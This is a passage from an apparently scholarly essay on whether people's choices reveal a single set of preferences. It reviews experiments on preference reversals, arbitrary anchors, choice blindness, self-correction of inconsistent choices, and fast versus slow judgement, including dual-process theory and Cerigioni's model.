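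Passing GARP doesn't show that a person has one set of values either. One Berkeley subject put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as if he cared only about the average payment, but split the tokens almost equally when the prices were close, as if he couldn't bear any risk. Choi and colleagues remark that he seems to switch between two kinds of behaviour that each make sense alone but don't fit together under the standard theory of risk. They then describe him with one utility function that puts extra weight on disappointing results, although they acknowledge that it doesn't explain most of his safe choices. He may have one unusual attitude to risk, or two attitudes that he switches between when prices reach a certain point. In either case, his choices could be orderly enough to pass GARP if he always switches at the same point.

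More generally, people may respond sensibly to prices while starting from an arbitrary value or a mistaken belief. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec call the first case "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant number sets what people will pay at first and they adjust sensibly from there. As an example of the second, suppose Nora expects to go to the gym nine or ten times a month, as the members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's mall survey did. Each January she compares contracts and passes and buys whichever makes that many visits cheapest. She switches to passes if the monthly fee goes up and switches back if it comes down. One ranking fits everything she buys, but in most years she pays for twice as many visits as she makes.

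## Experiments that ask the same question in different ways

In a budget experiment, a person answers one kind of question many times, so she may look consistent only because she relies on the same habit each time. Psychologists have set a harder test by asking about the same options in two different ways. If a person's answers come from a single ranking of the options, both ways of asking should produce the same ranking.

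Suppose an experimenter offers people two bets. The first gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The second gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. When asked which bet they would rather play, many people pick the first, the safe bet. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most of them name a higher price for the second, the long shot. Economists normally assume that people put a higher price on what they prefer, so these people have ranked the long shot both below and above the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

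In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with pairs like this one. In the first, 173 male students chose one bet from each of twelve pairs and about an hour later named a selling price for each bet. They reported the results for six of the pairs, and the other six gave almost identical results. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students priced the long shot higher, while 144 never priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 out of 4 on average, and just as high when they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

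| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Careless slips can't account for these numbers, as a small model makes clear. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and misreports his preference with probability *r* when he chooses and *s* when he names prices. He then chooses the safe bet and prices the long shot higher with probability

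*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*),

and makes the opposite reversal with probability

*pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*.

Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for *p* and found that *p*(1 − *p*) would have to lie between 0.27 and 0.32, which is impossible because it can never exceed 0.25. It comes closest when *p* is one half. The two formulas are then equal, so both reversals should be equally common, but in the first experiment one was about fourteen times as common as the other.

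The third experiment was carefully designed to make honest answers worthwhile. Each of the 14 students saw every bet three times and heard his earlier answers before giving a final one. The experimenter then spun a roulette wheel to produce an offer for the bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise he played it. Because his price affected only whether he sold, he could gain nothing by misstating what the bet was worth to him. Six students still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes.

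Economists suspected that something was wrong with the experiments. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Their precautions included paying students real money and letting them say they didn't care which bet they played. But the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found reversals there too.

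### Why prices and choices come apart

The usual explanation is that people give weight to different features of a bet in the two tasks. A price is a sum of money, and the obvious sum in a bet is its prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people start from the prize when they price a bet and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. This has little effect on the price of the safe bet, which is worth nearly as much as its prize, but it inflates the price of the long shot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

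Their second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. In pairs where the long shot carried the larger possible loss, students tended to choose the safe bet (the correlation across pairs was 0.82), but the size of the losses made no difference to their relative prices. The ratio between the two prizes was correlated with which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not with which one they chose (−0.03). One student in the third experiment defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was 7 in 36. He explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when naming his price.

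A person who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another may have circular preferences, or she may have mispriced a bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by including a sum of cash as a third option. Suppose she chooses a safe bet over a long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She is then offered $4 as an alternative to each bet. If she chooses the long shot over the $4 and the $4 over the safe bet, her choices are circular. If she chooses the $4 over the long shot, her $5 price was too high by the standard of her own choices. About a tenth of the reversals were circular, and most of the rest came from overpriced long shots.

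A defender of revealed preference could mostly save consistency by counting only choices as evidence and ignoring the prices people name. But that would leave out a lot. People have to name prices when they sell a house or bid in an auction, and economists often ask the public to name one when they want to know what a clean lake is worth to them.

A person who acts on both answers can also lose money. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who always chose a safe bet over a long shot, but settled on prices of 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet, buy that back for 400 and keep 150 points. Repeating these trades would make him a "money pump". Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students whose prices had contradicted their choices and pressed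 them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Even an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet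 more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy these things, so Ariely and colleagues tested an unpleasant noise that people could hear before putting a price on it. They played 132 people a 30-second scream over headphones, then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more for longer noises, in similar proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, although many people had heard the noise several times by then.

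In another version, with longer noises, some people started with 100 seconds and worked up to 600, while others started with 600 and worked down. Those who started at 100 seconds asked for $3.78 for that noise and $7.15 for the 600-second one. Those who started at 600 seconds asked for $5.16 for that noise and $2.01 for the 100-second one. Each group's prices rose sensibly with length, but the two groups priced every length differently.

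Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. The first question pushes a person towards some point in that range, and she then treats her first answer as a precedent. If she remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to respect transitivity (the rule that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C), she would never break it. She could therefore do well on the consistency tests in the last section just by remembering her earlier answers, even if her first choice had been close to arbitrary.

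Nora may still have likes and dislikes. At the end of one experiment, 90 people ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Their arbitrary starting numbers had changed the payments they asked for, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. Similarly, Nora might be sure that she would rather swim than lift weights but have no idea whether a swim is worth $8 or $20.

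Other researchers have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods or lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect than the original. A fifth of a class of 55 is only eleven people, so the threefold difference in keyboard prices was probably partly due to chance. The noise experiments are better evidence, but relying on the size of their effect would still be unwise. The evidence supports only the modest claim that irrelevant numbers sometimes move prices when people have no firm idea of what to pay.

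### Reasons for choices people did not make

People who treat their earlier answers as precedents may do so even when they are mistaken about what they answered. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested this in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

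Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the total was no more than about a quarter. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, sometimes citing a feature that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

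Faces are easy to confuse, and little depends on which one a person prefers, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the method on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with statements on topics such as whether the government should monitor email. When a participant turned the page, a strip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. When they went over their answers with the experimenter, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of the altered statements, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said. A year later the group published a similar experiment from a Swedish election campaign, in which they secretly changed voters' answers on the issues that divided the left from the right. The voters noticed 22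 percent of the changes, and 92 percent of the voters endorsed a summary score that put them in the wrong political camp.

A person who misses a swap may still have had a preference. She may have liked one face slightly better and then forgotten which, or trusted the experimenter more than her own memory. Someone who has just read out a statement with his own rating beside it may be too embarrassed to disown it. But if people can explain a choice they never made as easily as one they did, their explanations are poor evidence of the values they acted on.

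The trick can also affect what people choose next. When Johansson and colleagues (2014) let participants choose again between the same faces, the participants were more likely to pick a face that the experimenter had earlier passed off as their choice. In *Human Preferences and Risky Choices* (2012), a collection edited by Kusev, van Schaik and Juliusson, Chater, Johansson and Hall argue that people have no attitude to risk at all, only a history of past choices and explanations that shapes the next choice. They expect people to choose consistently only when the choices look alike on the surface.

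### Constructed or discovered?

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) gives the best-known interpretation of these findings. In his view, people often have no preference until a question prompts them to form one, and how they form it depends on what the question draws their attention to. For example, pricing a bet draws attention to the prize, and a social security number gives a buyer a starting point for deciding what to pay.

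This can also happen outside gambling. Ariely and colleagues cite an example from Hsee and colleagues (1999) about two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but has a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw both together preferred the second, but people who considered one at a time thought better of the first, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 5,000 jobs was a lot.

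Slovic's thesis that people construct their preferences is easy to exaggerate. Experimenters choose pairs of bets that are close in value, whereas nobody needs to construct a preference for winning $40 over winning $4. People who do construct their answers can still do so systematically. In *Human Preferences and Risky Choices*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that apparently inconsistent behaviour can come from simple strategies that interact with the situation. A student who always looks at the odds when he chooses and at the prize when he names a price will reverse his preferences every time, so his answers are predictable even though no single ranking fits them.

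Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to get rid of the reversals in 1979, suggested an alternative in 1996 that economists call the discovered-preference hypothesis: people have coherent preferences but have to find out what they are. In his view, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but their choices come to reflect what they want once they have practice, feedback and something at stake. If he is right, many of the experiments above tested people before they had finished learning.

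Markets provide that kind of practice, and some reversals fade there. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared choices and prices inside and outside markets, with varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James note that they made reversals less frequent. After several rounds of an auction, people overpriced the long shot less consistently.

But fewer reversals need not mean that people have discovered what things are worth to them. According to Ariely and colleagues, bidders in that kind of auction adjusted their prices towards the market price, which reflected what other people had bid. They saw the same thing in their own auction, where groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to a noise. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but not between groups that had started from different arbitrary numbers.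 People who had first considered an offer of $1 earned an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. If each bidder had been discovering what the noise was worth to her, bids in the two sets of groups should have moved closer together.

Stronger support for Plott comes from John List's (2003) experiments with collectors of sports memorabilia. List studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. He gave each visitor to a trading fair one of two souvenirs, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference, about half of the visitors should have swapped. Slightly under half of the professional dealers and a similar share of the most active collectors did, but fewer than one in ten inexperienced collectors did. This difference may arise because people who don't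 cling to their possessions are more likely to become dealers. To check, List (2011) encouraged some collectors, chosen at random, to trade more, and they became more willing to swap.

Not every kind of experience has this effect. The casino patrons had plenty of practice with bets and still reversed their preferences. A dealer who refuses good swaps makes less money, whereas a roulette player almost never has to name a selling price for a bet, so he has little chance to notice that he overprices long shots. If this is the reason, practice removes the particular habits that leave people worse off, and we can't count on it to bring out a complete set of preferences.

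Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec point out in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that if people don't know what they want, economists can no longer assume that voluntary trades make both sides better off.

### Letting people correct themselves

Experimenters can show people their inconsistent choices and ask what they want to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first explained six rules of consistent choice, using coloured circles in place of bets, and asked participants whether they wanted a computer to apply each rule for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the rules. Finally, those who had endorsed a rule and broken it saw their endorsement and the conflicting choices side by side. They could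 change their choices, withdraw their support for the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and each decision could affect their pay.

About 85 percent of students endorsed each rule. To check whether they were just being agreeable, Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed in six opposite rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10 percent endorsed these. But students who endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, while the others broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

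| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Withdrew support for the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same choice | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option she didn't pick doesn't change her pick | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change her pick | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change her pick | 34% | 16% | 47% |
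| Pick the lottery with better chances at every level of prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All 468 conflicts | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(The few remaining students changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

When students resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the rule and treated their own choices as mistakes. They corrected themselves most often where the conflict was easy to see. The last three rules in the table involve lotteries that combine several chances, and students left many of those conflicts unresolved. The last rule was also the one that the most students had endorsed, which suggests that they wanted to obey it but couldn't tell how it applied. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from disagreement. Tiredness may also have contributed, because students left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, though the trend was weak in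 the main experiment.

Some of the revisions may reflect a willingness to go along with any rule. Students who had endorsed an opposite rule changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent of conflicts. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data by comparing each rule with its opposite. Students were clearly more willing to correct themselves to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about removing options. For "same pair, same choice", the opposite rule had produced only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about removing options. They confirmed the main results, though the effects were smaller.

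Even these two rules may lose their appeal when people have a reason to break them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the opposite rules, which they thought had made the sensible ones look too good. They also let participants revise all their choices, whether or not they had endorsed a rule, and picked lotteries that give a person grounds for regret. In one example, a number from 1 to 100 decides what both lotteries pay:

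| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, and the first gives a better chance of winning something (62 percent against 58), so the rule about better chances favours the first. But someone who chooses the first has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and knowing that the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who dreads that outcome might sensibly choose the second.

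Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70 percent were intentional, meaning that the participant kept her choices and in the end did not endorse the rule. The other 30 percent were mistakes. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity. The choice of lotteries can explain why this differs from the earlier results, since the students in the earlier study mostly had no obvious reason to break the rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that gave participants one. Sen's dinner guest had a reason of this kind when she left the last apple. If "nothing" and "nothing when I could have had €30" count as different outcomes, a person who fears regret may still have a consistent ranking.

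Revision therefore removes the inconsistencies that people can recognize and don't want to defend, but it doesn't show whether they had a preference all along. The student with the money-pump problem could have become consistent by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet, and an observer who saw only the corrected answers would take either as his true ranking. To test whether people already had a preference, an experimenter would have to vary something irrelevant beforehand, such as an arbitrary starting price, and see whether their corrected answers stayed the same.

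## Experiments on fast and slow judgement

The students who corrected their lottery choices had time to think again and could see that their choices conflicted. Many psychologists would say the students answered first by intuition, which produces judgements quickly and without conscious steps, and then by reasoning. If the two often disagree, an economist who records a person's choices may be mixing the results of both. The disagreement could mean that one answer corrects a mistake in the other, or that the person has two sets of values.

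Dual-process theory is the view that judgement comes from two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a "default-interventionist" version, in which the fast process produces an answer by default and the slow one sometimes intervenes to replace it. The name distinguishes this version from theories in which both processes run side by side and compete.

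Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processes as those that start automatically when something triggers them and make little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Examples include recognizing a face and using a skill practised until it needs no attention. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and allow a person to suppose something she doesn't believe and work out what would follow. Nora would need this kind of thinking in January to imagine a wet Tuesday evening in March. Type 2 thinking is usually slow and conscious, and it often gives better answers to unfamiliar problems, but Evans and Stanovich don't include these features in the definition.

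They expect people to override a first answer only when a problem is difficult or new and they care enough to make the effort. People are less likely to reconsider an answer that feels right, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. More able people are more likely to resist a tempting answer, but mainly when the experimenter has told them to reason logically.

### Separating the first answer from the second

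Experimenters try to suppress slow thinking by setting a tight deadline or by giving people something to memorize while they answer. Evans and Stanovich illustrate the reasoning behind these methods with two arguments of the same form:

- No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No millionaires are hard workers, and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich.

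Neither conclusion follows, but 71 percent of people accepted the first argument and only 10 percent accepted the second, presumably because its conclusion is absurd. Under time pressure or a memory load, people rely even more on whether they believe the conclusion, and they reason less logically. If time pressure and memory load only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of belief.

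In the two-response design, each person answers the same problem twice, first against a deadline, usually while holding something in memory, and then with as much time as she likes. This can show whether she changed her mind, which a comparison between hurried and unhurried groups cannot. Bago and De Neys (2017) used the design to test the corrective assumption, which holds that careful thinkers succeed by correcting their intuitions. If that is right, most people whose second answer is correct should have got the first one wrong.

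In the standard problem in this research, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, then *b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

*The Smart System 1* (2019), also by Bago and De Neys, presents seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that cast doubt on the corrective view. Most people get the problem wrong both times, but among those who end up with the right answer, more had it from the start than corrected themselves. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the result to simpler tasks, such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. There too, people who ended up with the correct answer had often given it at the first attempt.

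Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, in *The smart intuitor*, compared these results with measures of cognitive capacity. Capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but only at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. People who reason well seem to do so mostly because they have better intuitions. Some of those intuitions may come from earlier effort, since someone who has solved many similar problems may no longer need to work through them. That would fit Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 1 processes, but it gives deliberate correction a smaller role than their theory suggests.

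### De Neys's revision

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), the psychologist Wim De Neys calls the underlying mistake "exclusivity", the assumption that intuition can produce only one of two competing answers. He finds it in theories of logic, generosity and moral judgement. The assumption makes it hard to explain how people know when to start thinking. If intuition can produce only the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, it gives a person no reason to look for another answer.

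De Neys proposes instead that a problem can prompt several intuitions at once. When one is much stronger than the others, people give that answer. When two are about equally strong, people feel uncertain and deliberate until one is clearly stronger. On this account, people can be drawn to the right answer even when they get a problem wrong. In *Second-guess*, Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) note that people who give a tempting wrong answer can often tell that it is questionable.

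De Neys's critics accept some of this. Dewey argues that the exclusivity assumption makes sense if it concerns which process selects the final answer, not which one can generate it. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, say that exclusivity is well supported in research on how people work out what others think. Feiman (2023) raises the most far-reaching objection in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, arguing that experiments that set two processes against each other reveal little about what the losing process could have done alone. Feiman thinks De Neys's own model has the same problem. A person who says "10 cents" under pressure might still be able to reach "5 cents" intuitively if no more tempting answer came to mind.

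### When the second answer is not a correction

Everyone who attempts the bat-and-ball problem wants the correct price, and anyone who adds up the two prices can see that 10 cents is wrong. The difference between a fast wrong answer and a slow right one therefore does not reveal two sets of values.

There is no such check when someone gives a stranger $5 on impulse and, after thinking about it, wishes she had given $2. She may have made a mistake, such as overlooking how much the gift would cost her, or followed a habit from dealings with friends, who tend to return favours. Neither explanation would count against unity. A third would, namely that she cares about generosity when she acts quickly and about her own savings when she reflects, and has no settled view of how to weigh them.

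*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, provides the best-known evidence of such a gap. In its main game, four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar a player contributes therefore produces two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to her. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

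Rand and colleagues explained the result by habit. In daily life people meet again and have reputations to protect, so cooperation usually benefits them, and they bring the habit into the laboratory. They notice only on reflection that it doesn't benefit them in a single anonymous game. On this explanation, the gap between fast and slow choices comes from a habit that doesn't fit the situation, so even a reliable gap would be weak evidence of divided values.

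It does not seem to be reliable. In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues combined new runs of one of the experiments from 21 laboratories. About 66 percent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, and 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too early. The size of the effect depended on whether the analysis included these people:

| Extra contributions under time pressure | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
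|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |

(The points are percentages of the money each person could have contributed.)

The second row is misleading because people who manage to answer within ten seconds may differ from those who don't, perhaps because generous people find the decision easier. Leaving out everyone who was late removes the slower people from one group but not the other, so the groups can differ even if time pressure has no effect on anyone. The comparison that includes everyone avoids this problem, but it is less sensitive because only a third of the people given the deadline met it. Still, if the deadline had made that third 10 points more generous and had not affected the others, the overall gap should have been about 3 points, and the laboratories found almost no gap.

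Later reviews found at most a small effect. Rand's own 2019 review of 91 experiments found that encouraging intuition or limiting deliberation raised cooperative choices by 3.1 percent on average. De Neys cites this figure as a sign that any effect must be small. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) also found a small positive effect in 82 experiments, but it depended entirely on six in which the experimenters encouraged people to rely on emotion. Those instructions may simply have led people to think that generosity was the expected answer.

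The average change could be near zero even if reflection makes some people more generous and others less so. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys looked for such changes in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices* (2021), which applies the two-response design to economic games. In seven studies, most people whose final choice was generous had already made that choice under pressure, as had most people whose final choice was selfish. Some may have repeated their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, just as people in the pricing experiments treated their first price as a precedent. But if people commonly had separate sets of values for quick and careful decisions, more of them should have switched.

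### Hungry shoppers and full ones

Researchers can look for a division more directly with the consistency tests used in budget experiments. In *A Dual-Process Model of Economic Decision Making*, Stamos, Bruyneel and colleagues (2018) had 67 students divide imaginary budgets among carrots, raisins, chocolate and crisps at twelve sets of prices. Each student did this twice, a week apart, once after at least four hours without food and once after a full meal. Stamos and colleagues assumed that hungry people would rely more on intuition.

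The students chose more chocolate and crisps when they were hungry, an average of 212 grams compared with 178. They were equally consistent when hungry and when full, with efficiency scores of about 0.97. The researchers then combined six choices from each state, keeping the same twelve sets of prices, and the average score over 200 random combinations fell to 0.93. Combining two sessions had little effect on the scores of students in the control groups, who were hungry both times or full both times.

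In a second experiment, 64 students made the choices once while remembering eight different consonants and once while remembering the same consonant repeated eight times. This time they received some of the food they chose. Their scores were about 0.94 with either memory task, but 0.91 when the researchers combined the two sets of choices.

A divided person's choices should form two orderly patterns that conflict when combined. But hunger is a poor test of division, because food benefits a hungry person more. A student with one settled set of values may still value crisps more before lunch than after it. The memory experiment is harder to explain this way, since remembering consonants doesn't increase a person's need for food. However, combining the sessions lowered scores by only about 0.025, compared with 0.009 in the control groups, and this difference was only just statistically significant.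 Someone busy remembering letters may also pay less attention to how healthy the food is, even though she cares about her health as much as ever.

I think these experiments show that a person's state can change which ranking her choices fit. They do not show whether she has a further view about which ranking should prevail. To find that out, the researchers would have had to show students both sets of choices and ask which they wanted to keep.

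### Are there really two processes?

Some psychologists doubt that the mind divides in this way. Melnikoff and Bargh argue in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the features said to define each type don't reliably occur together. A skilled typist, for example, intends to write each word but gives almost no thought to her fingers, so her typing has features of both types. If features such as intention, awareness and effort can vary separately, there is little reason to sort thinking into two types.

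Evans and Stanovich had already answered an earlier version of this objection. They say that no serious theory requires every mental process to fall into just two of the 64 combinations that six two-way distinctions allow. A theory needs only one feature that reliably separates the types, and for Type 2 they choose the use of working memory to think about hypothetical situations.

This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to use. Evans and Stanovich themselves call it a fallacy to assume that a fast answer must come from a Type 1 process. Thompson (2018) also reports that people can judge an argument quickly whether they go by belief or by logic. So an economist who has only a record of choices and response times cannot use speed to sort the choices into intuitive and deliberate ones.

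Ian Krajbich and colleagues made a related criticism in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015). They pointed out that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, whichever option they prefer. Many psychologists describe such decisions with a single process that accumulates evidence. In a simple version, a running total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate *v*, with random noise of size *σ*. The person chooses one option if the total reaches *a* and the other if it reaches −*a*. The probability of the first choice and the average time are

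*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*σ*²)) and *T* = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*σ*²).

A stronger preference means a *v* farther from zero, which makes the favoured choice more likely and the decision faster.

Suppose Ann strongly prefers to give, with *v* = 1, while Ben slightly prefers to keep his money, with *v* = −0.25. Let *a* be 2 and *σ* be 1, and measure time in seconds. Ann gives 98 percent of the time and takes 1.9 seconds on average. Ben gives 27 percent of the time and takes 3.7 seconds. Both use the same process, and neither is faster when giving than when keeping. But if they make equally many decisions and an observer pools them, the generous choices take 2.3 seconds on average and the selfish ones 3.7. The observer might wrongly conclude that generosity is intuitive and selfishness needs thought.

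Krajbich and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how much generosity cost the giver and benefited others. These changes could make selfish choices slower than generous ones, make them faster, or remove the difference. Once the researchers accounted for the strength of people's preferences, they found no evidence that either kind of choice was systematically faster.

Experiments with deadlines avoid part of this problem because the experimenter decides who must hurry. But if hurried people settle for less evidence, a single process can still produce a shift in their choices. Halving *a* to 1 raises Ben's chance of giving from 27 to 38 percent, only because his choices have become more random. If a group mostly gave when rushed and mostly kept its money when not, that would be a convincing sign of a separate generous intuition, since extra randomness alone can't move people past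 an even split.

None of this proves that there is only one process. Evans and Stanovich also rely on brain scans and on the link between ability and certain kinds of answer, which a theory of response times alone doesn't explain. But the two sides may be closer than they sound. *Only One?* (2013), a reply to Evans and Stanovich, says that their default-interventionist model resembles the single-process theory it is meant to oppose. De Neys thinks his own argument holds whether the two kinds of thinking differ in kind or only in degree. A more practical question for someone who wants to learn what people value is which choices to use as evidence.

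### Setting aside the automatic choices

In *Dual Decision Processes* (2016), the economist Francesco Cerigioni proposes a way to answer it without response times. In his model, a person who faces a choice first compares the situation with earlier ones. A function *σ* (here a measure of similarity, not noise) gives each pair of situations a score between 0 and 1. If the score for some earlier situation is above her personal threshold *α*, and what she chose then is available now, she repeats that choice automatically. Otherwise she deliberates and takes the option she ranks highest. Only these deliberate choices reveal her preferences.

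Suppose Nora eats in an office canteen that sometimes changes its layout. In this table, similarity is the score for the most similar earlier day whose dish is still on the menu.

| Day | Menu | Nora's choice | Similarity | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup, salad | salad | none | deliberate |
| 2 | salad, curry | curry | 0.3 | deliberate |
| 3 | salad, curry | salad | 0.9 | automatic |
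| 4 | curry, pie | curry | 0.2 | deliberate |

Nora chose curry over salad on day 2 and salad over curry on day 3, so the record as a whole is inconsistent. Cerigioni's method begins with the choices that can't be repetitions. She had never chosen salad before day 1 or curry before day 2, so she must have deliberated on both days. Day 4 was even less like her earlier experience than day 2 was, so she must have deliberated then too.

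Deliberate choices can't contradict one another in this model, so every inconsistent cycle must contain at least one automatic choice. The choice made in the cycle's most familiar situation, here day 3, must be automatic, and so must any choice in a more familiar situation. The remaining choices show that Nora prefers curry to salad, salad to soup, and curry to pie. Her threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so a choice in a situation with a score of 0.6 might remain unclassified.

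This is an elegant way to recover a ranking from an inconsistent record, and the model is testable because some records would violate it. But its assumptions are strong. In the basic version, the economist must know how similar any two situations seem to Nora, and Nora must remember all of her past choices. Cerigioni shows that the approach can still work if Nora's memory is limited or if the economist has only partial information about similarity. He still assumes, for simplicity, that people deliberate without error, which is hard to accept after the experiments in which students knowingly endorsed a rule and then broke it. The model also assumes that preferences stay the same. If Nora stopped liking curry after day 2, the method would wrongly classify her choice on day 3 as automatic.

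The method also treats intuition as only repetition. Someone who sees the bat-and-ball problem for the first time and immediately answers "10 cents" has no earlier answer to repeat, so a choice made in the same way would count as deliberate. If a salesman hurried Nora into her first gym contract, her signature would count as evidence of what she prefers. But if she decided years ago to be honest and now tells the truth without thinking, the method would exclude most of her honest acts, even though they express a value she chose.

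## Experiments on moral intuition

Nora's honesty is unlikely to be a special case. If people usually make moral judgements without conscious thought, an economist who counts only deliberate choices will discard most of the evidence about their moral values. That is a loss only if quick moral judgements express something people care about.

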